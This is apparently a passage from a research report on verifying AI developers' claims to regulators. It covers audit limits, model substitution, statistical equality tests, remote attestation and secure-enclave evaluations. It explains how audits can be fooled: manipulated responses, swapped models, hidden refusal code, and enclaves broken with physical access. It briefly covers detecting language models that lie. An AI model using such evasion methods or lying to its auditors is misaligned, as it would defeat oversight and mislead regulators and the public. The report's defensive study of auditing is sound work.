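The toy regulator did badly when it knew nothing about the filter's rule. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that this is a general problem with models flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. For such models, the widest remaining gap is

2 − (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of each group's inputs that the regulator has asked about, and a gap of 1 means 100 percentage points. In the toy case *a* and *b* are both one half, which gives 1, as before. If there were 5 million conversations in each language and the regulator asked about 500 of each, the gap would be 1.9998, barely below the maximum of 2.

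The formula depends only on how many questions the regulator asks in each group. Selecting the questions cleverly is no better than choosing them at random, because if any pattern is possible, the answer about one conversation carries no information about the next.

No real model is completely flexible, so Godinot and colleagues also ran experiments. They took four common types of yes-or-no classifier, from simple linear formulas to large collections of decision trees, tried about 500 settings and audited a random tenth of the data. The remaining gap was wider for more flexible models. For the most flexible tree models, it came close to the maximum of 2 on data about income and on data about students' exam results, although the effect was weaker on data about criminal reoffending. Linear models were much easier to audit on the two larger datasets.

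They conclude that no method of auditing the large models now in production is more efficient than random sampling, but this is an extrapolation, since they tested classifiers on tables of data and no language models. The widest gap is also a worst case. A company would reach it only by running a filter that flagged nearly every English conversation and almost no Polish ones, or the reverse, and its users would notice. Random sampling is still a good way to measure the model that is running during the audit. About 400 random questions in each language would give the flag rate to within 5 points, however many conversations there were. But those 800 answers would not give the regulator a guarantee about the model that runs next month.

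### Using what the regulator already knows

The theory so far assumes that the answers come from the real model, even if the company replaces it later. But a company could alter the answers it sends to the regulator and leave its users' model unchanged. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) proposed that the auditor use examples for which it already has the right answers. For a misuse filter, these might be conversations that experts have already judged. The auditor then checks whether the answers treat the groups equally and whether they agree well enough with the experts. A company that wants to hide a gap between groups has to change some of its answers, and if many of the changes are from right to wrong, the auditor will detect the manipulation from the error rate.

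The auditor has to keep the examples secret, because a company that knew them could look for answers that were both fair and close enough to the experts' judgements. Such answers always exist under the paper's assumptions.

The method can fail even with secret examples. If the experts' judgements show no gap between the groups, a company that alters its answers to look fair may also bring them closer to the experts', so the auditor would see nothing odd. The method is also weak on hard tasks. Honest models in the experiments disagreed with the known answers in roughly 10% to 20% of cases, so the auditor had to tolerate errors, and a dishonest company could hide altered answers among them. In tests on census employment data and photographs of celebrities, a company could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. Giving the auditor more examples solved the problem for recognising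 smiles, which models do well. On the other tasks, a company could still hide some of the gap from an auditor with 5,000 examples.

### How much would more access help?

Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor gains from more access, more questions and more computing power. For their experiment on manipulation, they trained 1,500 small classifiers, each on 2,000 randomly generated examples. Each classifier took five numbers, passed them through three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units, and output a yes or no.

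They then simulated a developer that cheats. When the auditor asked about one input, the developer returned the model's response to a different one. The developer chose a similar input for which the model gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence, so that the false response looked normal.

The auditor was another neural network, which received the question and the response and classified the response as honest or manipulated. At the lowest level of access, it received only the yes or no. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers varied the number of questions per classifier from one to 1,400 and the auditor's size from about 500 to 100,000 parameters. They trained the auditor on about 1,050 of the classifiers and tested it on about 240 others.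 They measured success by the chance that the auditor rated a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

With only the yes or no, the auditor scored about 0.5 no matter how many questions it asked or how large its network was. The raw score added 0.08 on average, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing. The first layer, nearest the input, added 0.05, probably because it still carries traces of which input the model was really processing. Together these bring the average to about 0.69, which includes auditors that asked very few questions. Asking more questions helped, up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger network made little difference beyond the smallest sizes.

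These results depend heavily on how carefully the developer cheats. In an earlier version, the developer chose the nearest input with the opposite answer, without matching the model's confidence. Those inputs tended to be borderline cases with scores near zero, so an auditor that could see the raw score caught the cheating almost perfectly.

Access to the model's internals mattered much less when the developer was honest and the auditor only wanted to measure a difference between two groups, because the outputs already contained the information the auditor needed. In an experiment with 1,650 other classifiers, asking 100 questions instead of four reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points for all but the smallest networks, while access to the internals reduced it by 1 to 3.

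The third experiment used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the auditor had to detect when the model itself was lying. Seeing one hidden layer helped a good deal, and an auditor with that layer and 3,000 transcripts scored 0.98. Auditors with full access and all the data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds.

The manipulation result counts against query-only oversight, which gives the regulator the lowest level of access. But the result comes from a classifier with five inputs, which is much simpler than a chatbot. A written reply contains far more information than a yes or no, and a regulator might notice that it fitted the question badly, so the score of 0.5 could be too pessimistic for language models. Other parts of the set-up favoured the auditor. It learned from thousands of responses already labelled as honest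 or manipulated, which no regulator has, and the hidden layers it saw came from a real run of the model on the wrong input, whereas a determined developer might fabricate those too. Goyal and colleagues warn that their curves do not represent every kind of audit.

### Testing one model and serving another

A developer could also pass every test honestly with a model the public never uses. Model substitution means testing or reporting on one model while serving the public another.

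Meta faced this accusation in April 2025, when it released Llama 4 Maverick. The model took second place on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. According to a report by The Verge, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Meta acknowledged in fine print that it had entered an "experimental chat version" optimised for conversation, which was not the version it had released. The software developer Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results, changed its rules and added the public version to the leaderboard. That version ranked below older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* ranked it 32nd.

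In Meta's defence, LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental", as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. But Meta did not tell readers of the leaderboard that the score did not apply to the model they could download, so the score was misleading about the product even though it was accurate for the model tested.

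A company can also gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model and publicising only the best score, part of which will be luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) attributes more than a dozen private models on the same leaderboard to Meta, based on replies in which the models identified themselves as Llama.

LMArena could settle the matter because Meta had published the weights of the released version, so anyone could run it. A regulator usually has to compare two interfaces from the outside, such as the one the developer provides for testing and the one the public uses. It cannot rely on sending both the same prompt and checking whether the replies match, because language models generate text partly at random, so the same model will often reply differently the second time.

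*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) solved this by comparing many replies at once. The test collects several replies to each prompt from both interfaces and counts how often two replies have the same word, or piece of a word, in the same position. If both interfaces serve the same model, replies from different interfaces should match about as often as replies from the same interface. To check whether a difference could be chance, the software can repeatedly shuffle the replies between the two groups and count how often the shuffled groups differ as much as the real ones.

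The researchers set the test to wrongly flag an identical model 5% of the time. With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it detected altered models 77.4% of the time in the median case. The alterations included hidden watermarks and quantization, which means storing the weights less precisely to save money. In a harder version of the test that compared the replies letter by letter, it always detected a swap between models from different families, but it detected swaps between some pairs within the Llama family only about 75% of the time. This is a problem for a regulator because a developer that substitutes a model will probably use a close relative of the one the regulator tested.

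Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine companies that sold access to Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each service ran one of four Llama models, and each test cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the weights Meta had published. If all 31 had matched, the test should have flagged only one or two. Customers of those eleven services who thought they were using Meta's exact model were wrong, though the companies were not necessarily dishonest. A provider might have compressed the model or set up its software badly.

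The test is much weaker when a provider substitutes only some of the replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when 20% of replies came from another model, the test flagged the provider about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from the quantized version. An honest provider could also fail the test just by running the same weights on different software.

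The newest test, *API-TAIL* (October 2026), is considerably better on both counts. It allows for the many legitimate ways to run a model. Across two families of models, it kept to its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services. After a few hundred requests, it could detect a provider that substituted 10% of replies. Each audit took a few minutes on a graphics processor and cost a few cents in fees.

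The auditor uses that processor time to score the replies with its own copy of the model, which a regulator will not have if the developer keeps the weights secret. The test by Gao and colleagues needs only replies, so the regulator could still use it to compare the testing interface with the public one. The regulator would first have to ask about any hidden instructions or filters the developer adds to the public product, because these change the replies even when the weights are the same.

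The developer must also not know which requests come from the regulator. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, since a provider that recognised a test could send those requests to the approved model and everyone else's to the cheaper one. Hardware that signs a record of which model produced each reply would rule this out more directly.

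A regulator that asks about last quarter cannot go back and question last quarter's model, but it can collect replies regularly and compare each new batch with the old ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes such a method, which needs no access to the weights and aims to cost little enough for wide-scale monitoring. If the regulator in the invented case had saved a few hundred replies each month, it could at least check whether the model the developer now offers for testing behaves like the one the public was using when the 400 conversations took place.

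## Remote attestation: evidence of which program ran

Comparing replies lets a regulator infer which model produced them, but some chips can provide more direct evidence. In remote attestation, a chip signs a statement about which software it is running, and anyone can check the statement from a distance.

Companies also use the word "attestation" for documents they write themselves. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* covers both senses on one page, describing hardware protection alongside the attestations companies use to document approved uses of their models and meet reporting duties. When OpenAI attested that the transcripts it gave outside investigators were unredacted, this was the company's own statement, and its managers could choose what to say. In remote attestation, the hardware fills in the description of the software and signs it with a key that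 nobody at the company holds, so a developer has to run the approved program to get a report naming it.

### From the factory to the report

The manufacturer first burns secret numbers into each chip. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) explain in *Double Blind Evals* that the chip derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then tell a genuine chip's signature from an imitation, as long as the secrets stay secret. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out internet engineers' common vocabulary for the field. It warns that attackers who compromise the factory process for installing keys can forge reports.

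When the machine starts, code fixed in the hardware computes a hash of the next piece of software before handing over control. That piece hashes the one after it, and so on up through the operating system to the program itself. Engineers call this measurement. A layer cannot falsify its own hash, because the layer below records it before that layer runs.

The verifier, in this case the regulator, then sends a fresh random number, and the chip includes it in the report. Without this number, a developer could run the approved program once, save the report and send it again after switching to another program. But the number shows only that the chip signed the report after the regulator sent it. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, the measurements in the report may be much older. If an administrator can log in after start-up and change the program, the report will still describe the original.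 Attested software therefore has to run without remote login, a keyboard or a screen.

The report also has a small field that the program can fill with data of its own, which is what makes attestation useful for checking answers. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, set this out formally. A public program *f* takes an input *x* and, if needed, a secret *s*, and produces a result *r* = *f*(*x*, *s*). The chip signs two hashes together:

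*m* = the measurement of *f*, and *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*).

The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, confirms the random number, compares *m* with the value it expects for *f*, and recomputes *d* from the input and result it received. The developer does not have to disclose the secret.

Jin and colleagues built such a system for guardrails, the filters that check what an AI agent takes in and sends out. To test whether it could be cheated, they changed a line of the guardrail's code ten times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the agent's reply 100 times. The check caught every change and took about five milliseconds.

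### Why outsiders must be able to rebuild the software

A measurement is a string of characters that does not describe what the software does. If the program is closed and the regulator gets the expected value from its developer, a match proves very little. Imamura (2026) writes in *Attestable Audit* that the verifier learns only that "something with this digest is running". That program could print 40 regardless of what the logs contain.

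The usual remedy is to publish the source code so that outsiders can read it, compile it themselves and hash the result. This works only if the same source always compiles to exactly the same file, which programmers call a reproducible build. Ordinary builds are often not reproducible because the compiler inserts the date or the name of the source folder. Trask and colleagues note that a single person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitute.

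Few projects let outsiders reproduce the measurement. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of software for attested hardware. For 88 of them, the developers had not published both the source code and a reference version to compare it with. The researchers compiled 25 of the other 27 but could reproduce the measurement for only ten, including three that required unpublished information from the developers. One Microsoft framework gave the right measurement only after its developers revealed the name of the folder on their build machine. Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts, signed its production version with an undisclosed key, so nobody outside the project could rebuild it.

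About a quarter of the 115 were academic prototypes, for which rebuilding matters less. Even among the rest, only 12% were reproducible. Wilde and colleagues found that better documentation could overcome all but a few of the technical obstacles. Ten of the twelve developers they interviewed said they did not prioritise reproducibility or had not considered it.

Developers can also compile the software inside an attested machine. The chip then signs a statement linking the hash of the source to the measurement of the finished program. *Kettle* (2026) notes that this saves others the work of rebuilding the program, but they have to trust the hardware instead. Imamura adds a second attested program that runs automated checks on the same source, so an outsider can learn that a closed program passed the checks without seeing its code. The prototype only runs a syntax check and a security scanner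 on Python scripts.

A regulator that wants a count can avoid much of this trouble by writing and publishing the counting program itself, but the operating system underneath still matters. When Google let outside evaluators test one of its models on attested hardware, it used an operating system whose individual builds outsiders cannot reproduce, because the build process takes private signing keys as inputs. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that this requires others to trust the company more. The evidence still has some value because the system's source is public and outsiders have validated the build process, but a regulator investigating Google would have reason to want a different arrangement.

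### The Attestable Audits protocol

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for using attestation in tests of a model's behaviour. The developer wants to keep the weights private, the auditor wants to keep the test questions from the developer, and users want to know that the model answering them is the one that passed. The protocol uses a secure enclave, a hardware-protected area of a computer designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents.

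The developer may first need to shrink the model to fit. The enclave creates a pair of encryption keys and publishes an attestation that covers both its software and its public key. After checking the attestation, the developer encrypts the model so that only that enclave can open it. The enclave compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely, hashes both versions and returns the smaller one in encrypted form. Its attestation, in a public log, shows that the small model came from the large one.

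For the audit, a new enclave starts and proves in the same way what it is running. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off compartment, so that neither side's code can interfere with the measurements. It releases only one overall result and publishes it in the log with an attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

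When the model goes into service, another enclave downloads the earlier attestations and includes them in its own. The developer loads the model, and the enclave shuts down if its hash differs from the one in the log. A user who has checked the attestation can then send an encrypted question. The reply comes with a signed record linking the question, the answer, the model and its audit result. If the answer is bad, the user can show a regulator that an audited model produced it.

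Schnabl and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The table compares the enclave with an ordinary processor running the same compressed model and a graphics chip running the uncompressed version. A token is a word or a piece of one.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor | Graphics chip |
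|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost 2.2 times as much as the ordinary processor, mainly because it needed a larger machine. By the prices in the paper's table, it cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but that figure matches the ordinary processor's cost relative to the graphics chip. Generating 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the graphics chip.

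Compression explains only some of the lost accuracy. The enclave's model also had less room for text, and it sometimes gave replies that the software could not read as answers. Excluding those replies, its accuracy was 57.4%. In a separate comparison that counted only valid answers, the model scored 56.2% with its weights stored in four bits each, as in the enclave, and 57.5% with eight. Chance also affected the scores, since the same compressed model scored 48.6% on a larger ordinary processor.

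Similar accuracy does not show that the two versions are equally safe. Schnabl and colleagues let a developer deploy the full model based on an audit of the compressed one, which they treat as a valid approximation. The attestation proves where the compressed model came from, but not that it behaves like the full one. In their tests, versions compressed to two, four and eight bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic replies out of 500, and these numbers are too small to reveal much. In the invented case, forbidden help occurs in one conversation in 25,000, so 500 ordinary prompts would probably not produce an example from either version.

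### Newer chips

Most of the extra cost came from running a language model without a graphics chip, because Amazon's enclaves did not support one. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version with suitable graphics chips might cost as little as five times the normal price. Later measurements are much better. In *PAL*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) ran an attested test of the same Llama model on an Nvidia H100, a graphics chip with its own attestation. The full multiple-choice benchmark took about eight minutes. Hashing the inputs and producing the report accounted for 2.5% of that time when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 11% when the software read them from disk. These figures leave out any slowdown from the protected machine itself, because the baseline also ran on it.

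Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured that missing overhead on the newer B200 chip. Protection reduced the number of tokens the chip could process by 1% to 3% with careful configuration, and by 30% to 40% with standard settings. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology, but they compared protected and unprotected runs on the same machine, which is a fair test.

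Price is therefore no longer a strong reason to refuse attestation, at least for models that fit on one machine. The largest models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues leave attested evaluations at that scale to future work. Customer services have also lagged behind the hardware. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that Google sells attested machines but does not offer attested replies from Gemini through Vertex AI, its service for businesses. The paper estimates that companies could comply with a legal requirement within two to three years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), however, says that attestation on AI chips still needs research before governments can rely on it.

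### Counting the 400

Attestation suits counting logs well, and counting takes less computing power than testing a large model. Suppose the regulator in the invented case publishes a program that finds the 20,000 flagged conversations and counts those that meet the regulator's definition of forbidden help. Outsiders rebuild the program and agree on its measurement. The regulator sends a random number, and the developer runs the program on its own attested machine. The program counts 400 conversations and puts a hash of the logs, the random number and the total into the report, which the chip signs.

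The developer can no longer alter the count without being detected once the program has computed it. If a lawyer changes 400 to 40 in the letter, the figure will not match the signed hash. If an engineer changes the program to divide by ten, the program's measurement will not match the expected one. The developer also cannot quietly adopt a narrower definition of "help", because the definition is part of the program. The regulator gets these assurances without seeing any conversations.

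Ten million logs may not fit in protected memory. The program would then read them from an ordinary disk, and the developer could give it one set of logs to hash and another to count. Chantasantitam and colleagues deal with this by hashing each record, along with its position in the file, as the program reads it. The software multiplies these hashes and keeps only the remainder after division by a very large prime number. The order of multiplication does not affect the product, so the program can read the records in any order and still get the same fingerprint for the whole set.

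Fingerprinting takes about 2.5 milliseconds per record. It increased the running time for computing a simple statistic over 74 million short texts from about five and a half hours to more than nine and a half. At 2.5 milliseconds per record, eight processor cores could fingerprint the developer's 10 million logs in just under an hour.

### What the signed report does not cover

The report identifies the logs that went into the program, but it cannot show that they were all the logs. This is the input problem, in which a correct computation on false or incomplete data still gives a wrong answer. If 360 of the 400 bad conversations were already missing from the logs, the chip would sign a total of 40.

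A developer could also run the program on several selections of logs, using the same random number each time, and send only the report it liked best. Imamura describes a similar weakness in attested audits, where a developer may run many and disclose only the favourable ones. A certificate shows that one audit produced certain results, not that no audit ever failed. Imamura advises verifiers to specify which audits they require. For a count, the regulator would also have to know the correct hash of the logs before the program ran. Publishing every run in a public log would help, but whoever controls the machine could probably disconnect it before an unwelcome result was published.

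The measurement confirms that the program was the one the regulator expected, but not that the program was written correctly. If the regulator's programmer used the wrong time zone, or forgot that the mobile app stores its conversations in a different format, the count would be wrong and the report would still pass every check. The report also covers only the machine that produced it, so model substitution remains possible on unattested machines. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) concludes only that a successful check is evidence that the machine started with the approved software in a genuine enclave. Even that assumes the machine's owner has not broken the hardware's protection.

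Finally, the regulator may misinterpret the result. Jin and colleagues stress that proof that a guardrail ran is not proof that an agent is safe, because guardrails make mistakes and a malicious developer can study a public one to find ways around it. A counting program has similar problems if it uses a classifier, software that judges whether each conversation contains forbidden help. When Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a widely available safety classifier, it caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 59% of the examples it marked as unsafe were unsafe.

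If those rates held for the invented developer's logs, the program would find 216 of the 400 bad conversations and wrongly add about 150 harmless ones. The attested total would be about 366, close to the true 400 even though the program missed nearly half the real cases. In practice, the attested total could be much further off, because only one flagged conversation in 50 contains forbidden help, and even a low rate of false alarms among the other 19,600 would add hundreds to the count.

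## Secure enclaves: running a test that neither side can read

A regulator can publish a program that counts logs, but it needs to keep test questions secret because they lose their value once the developer has seen them. Suppose the regulator in the invented case doubts the developer's figure of 40 and writes 1,000 prompts resembling the conversations that the misuse filter flags. The model should give forbidden help in reply to about 20 of the prompts if 400 of the 20,000 flagged conversations really contained such help, but to only about two if the developer's figure is right. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, but a developer that had read the prompts could hide it by training the model to refuse those 1,000 and changing nothing else.

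A developer can also spoil a test by accident if prompts sent through its interface end up in its next model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. The regulator could avoid this by testing its own copy of the model, but then the developer would have to hand over the weights.

A secure enclave processes the prompts and the weights on a machine whose operator should be able to read neither. On an ordinary machine, attestation would show which program ran, but the machine's owner could still read every prompt in memory. In an enclave, the chip encrypts everything the program holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever goes to disk. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*,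 describes this as separating the company that runs the chip from the company that secures it, and both from whoever controls the data. The operator can still see when data arrives and how much, so it might guess the number of prompts, and it can switch the machine off.

The parties still need attestation, because encryption does not limit what the program inside the enclave can do. A program could expose the prompts by copying them to the developer's servers, without anyone breaking the encryption.

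### Approving code that neither side fully reveals

Cloud companies mostly sell enclaves to protect a customer from the cloud company itself. A test with two secrets must also protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues explain the idea with an old puzzle, in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short public program that takes both balances, names the richer person, deletes everything and stops. Each millionaire sends a balance only after checking from the attestation report that the enclave is running that program.

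This works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an AI test, the code may be secret too. The software that runs the model can reveal how the developer designed the model, and the evaluator's grading code can reveal what the evaluator is looking for. PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, lets each side black out parts of its code. The hidden parts may call only an agreed list of functions from public libraries, such as one that adds two tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the hidden code cannot either.

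One party rents the machine and starts the enclave. That party can turn the enclave off but has no other privilege. Both parties then check the attestation. Each may upload a mock version of its secret, such as a fake model or fake prompts in the right format, so that the other can write and debug its code. They then upload the real weights, prompts and code, and each reviews what the other has submitted. The enclave runs nothing until both approve. They also choose in advance whether one or both will receive the result.

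### The test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite

Google announced on 27 August 2026 that outsiders had tested one of its models in this way, and Trask and colleagues describe the method in the technical report on the test. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, call it the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is one of Google's smaller ones, so "frontier class" is generous, but its weights were a real trade secret.

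Two evaluators tested the model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used private prompts it had written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined supplied the software that managed the exchange.

AVERI's prompts came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Their suppliers had worked under strict non-disclosure terms, and MLCommons had not shared the prompts widely even within its own working groups. AVERI's staff encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's replies and graded them. Google could not see the prompts or replies, and neither evaluator could see the weights, according to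 OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

The test ran on a rented machine in Google's own cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts main memory and one Nvidia H100 graphics chip. Google sent the uncompressed weights into the enclave over an encrypted connection. Trask and colleagues did not measure the computing overhead themselves but cited a 2023 Nvidia article that put it at less than 5%. That figure is plausible, since Asad and Grunseid measured even lower overhead on a newer Nvidia chip that they had configured carefully. Legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

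Trask and colleagues report no scores, so the pilot provides no evidence about whether Gemini is safe. It does show that two organisations can complete such a test with real secrets.

### Five rows of data in 2024

OpenMined had rehearsed the procedure two years earlier with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government research body since renamed the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small test. Anthropic provided GPT-2, an old public model from OpenAI, as a stand-in for its own models. The institute provided five rows of a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio.

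With everyone on a call, it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test on five rows of data. Moving the data, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to run. Participants complained about the amount of technical detail and wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it.

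The model and the data in the 2024 rehearsal were public, so no secrets were at risk. The researcher could also see the model's full design, which a developer would normally want to hide. OpenMined itself says that the rehearsal did not reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets. The 2026 pilot did, but it ran on a machine owned by the company under test. The rehearsal was better in this respect, because it ran on Microsoft's cloud and Microsoft owned neither the model nor the questions.

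### What AVERI had to take on trust

Google's software for running Gemini uses some functions that are not in any public library. Rewriting it to use only public ones would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code or check it all against the list of approved functions. Google told AVERI, which accepted this.

AVERI therefore had to trust Google about part of the code, an operating system that outsiders could not rebuild, and an attestation report that Google's own services signed and verified. This much trust seems reasonable for a first attempt with a willing company, and Trask and colleagues plan to revisit all of it. It would be much less reasonable for a regulator that suspected Google of giving a false answer. A company that hosts its own examination also has a conflict of interest.

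### Four premises

Even an enclave without these gaps produces only a signed result. To draw a conclusion about a product from that result, a regulator has to accept four premises:

1. The chip's keys are secret, so nobody can read the enclave's memory or forge its reports.
2. The code that both sides approved is the code that ran.
3. The developer loaded the real model.
4. The model behaves under test as it does in use.

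Better hardware can strengthen the first two, but it cannot establish the other two by itself.

### Keys and physical access

Anyone who obtains the key that signs a chip's reports can produce valid reports of tests that never took place. In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can cheaply defeat current enclaves.

Cloud companies can reply that their customers never come near the machines, and that locked cages and cameras deter their own staff. This is fair when a hospital rents an enclave to analyze patient records, because the cloud company has little to gain from the records and a reputation to lose. But Schneier points out that enclaves are meant to protect against people with physical access.

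The reply fails if the regulated company owns the machine. Its staff can enter the room whenever they like and work on the hardware for months before the test, and the company has a motive to tamper with it. Trask and colleagues argue that users can rely on an enclave if they believe the host and the chip maker will not collude against them, but given the 2025 findings, a dishonest host may not need the chip maker's help.

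Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers an even harder version of this problem. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is an enclave.) Under an international AI treaty, the inspected country would hold the machines and might also have influence over the company that made the chips. Gloria Z expects engineers to fix most of the known security flaws in time, and notes that demand for private chatbots gives companies a commercial reason to do so. But those companies mainly need protection against a dishonest operator who cuts corners, and would gain little from paying for defences against a government.

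### Who should own the machine

Each side has a good reason not to let the other host the test. If the host broke the enclave, a developer could read the prompts and invent the result, while a regulator could copy the weights, which is what the developer was trying to prevent.

A neutral host, such as a university computing centre or a cloud company with no stake in the developer, has less to gain from either secret. Both sides could inspect the machine beforehand and have someone present during the test, which would make tampering harder to hide. The developer would still have to send its weights to one more place, and a thief might find it easier to bribe the host's staff than the developer's. The largest models also need machines that few neutral organisations have. A regulator could reasonably accept these difficulties for a serious investigation and use the developer's own machines for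 routine tests, provided it treats the routine results as weaker evidence.

Using several chip makers addresses a different risk. If one maker loses its keys or secretly hands them to someone, every report from its chips becomes doubtful. A regulator could repeat the test on another maker's chips, so a forger would need both sets of keys. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust this way, and thinks treaty parties would probably not accept chips from makers based in only one country. However, the 2025 attacks worked against the enclaves of all three big makers, so this precaution would do little to stop an owner with physical access. Using several makers is also hard to arrange for AI. The two pilots used processors from different companies, Intel and AMD, but both relied on the same Nvidia graphics chip.

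In the longer run, chip makers could publish their security designs for outsiders to examine. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already do this for some components, and companies use a few of the designs in commercial products. Outsiders can still see very little of what happens in the factory.

### Settings and hidden code

An attestation report identifies the software that started, but the result may also depend on something that wasn't measured. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's enclave design in which the security firm Trail of Bits paid particular attention to such omissions. They can include optional features or values that the operating system passes to a program as it starts. In the invented case, an unmeasured setting that turned on an extra refusal filter could reduce the number of forbidden replies from 20 to two, even though every measured file matched the version the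 regulator had approved.

Engineers can deal with this by having the enclave first start a small program that checks its settings against a measured list of permitted ones and stops if anything differs. Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave services, does something similar. It is still hard to think of every setting that matters, so a regulator would want an independent security firm to look for any that its own staff had missed.

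Hidden code is harder to deal with. PySyft's list of approved functions stops the hidden parts from sending the prompts to the developer, but it does not ensure that they compute the right answer. A step that recognises dangerous topics and makes a refusal more likely needs only ordinary arithmetic, so it could pass the check. The evaluator would see a very cautious model and have no way to know why.

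The regulator could require the developer to combine the weights and the hidden code into a single package, hash it, and serve the public from that same package. A developer that added a refusing step for the test would then have to include it in the version its customers use. This would remove most of the reason for adding the step, but only if the regulator can confirm that the public gets the same package.

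### Whose weights are in the enclave?

The secrecy that protects the weights also prevents the evaluator from recognising them. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, the developer supplies the model, and no step compares it with the one customers use. The developer could therefore substitute a more cautious variant of its product, and the enclave would test it and still produce a valid signature.

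The most direct remedy is for the public service to attest to its model too, as in the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues, which requires the deployed model to have the same hash as the audited one. The hash has to cover everything that affects behaviour. Gloria Z warns that a carelessly designed scheme might not fix the order of the values it hashes, perhaps to hide the model's structure, or might hash the weights before the software compresses them. Two models that behave differently could then have the same hash without anyone breaking the hash function.

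The same machine could also run a second enclave with another model. The two are isolated from each other, so the approved enclave's report would reveal nothing about the second one. Users' apps could help by refusing to send messages to any server that fails an attestation check. Apple and WhatsApp have built private AI services along these lines. A developer that writes its own app could remove the check, but outsiders could examine the app and notice.

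Where no such service exists, the regulator can compare the enclave's replies with the public product's. It could send both a few hundred prompts that it does not mind revealing, and apply the statistical test by Gao and colleagues. The secret prompts would stay in the enclave. As before, the comparison is least reliable when the enclave holds a close relative of the public model. The enclave would also have to include the product's filters and hidden instructions.

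Gloria Z mentions another possible check, on the machines that serve the public. An inspector gives a chip a short time to complete a calculation that uses the approved weights. The chip cannot finish in time unless the weights are already in its fast memory. Such checks might catch a developer that had swapped the model, though they are still unproven on the largest models in everyday service.

### Models that recognise a test

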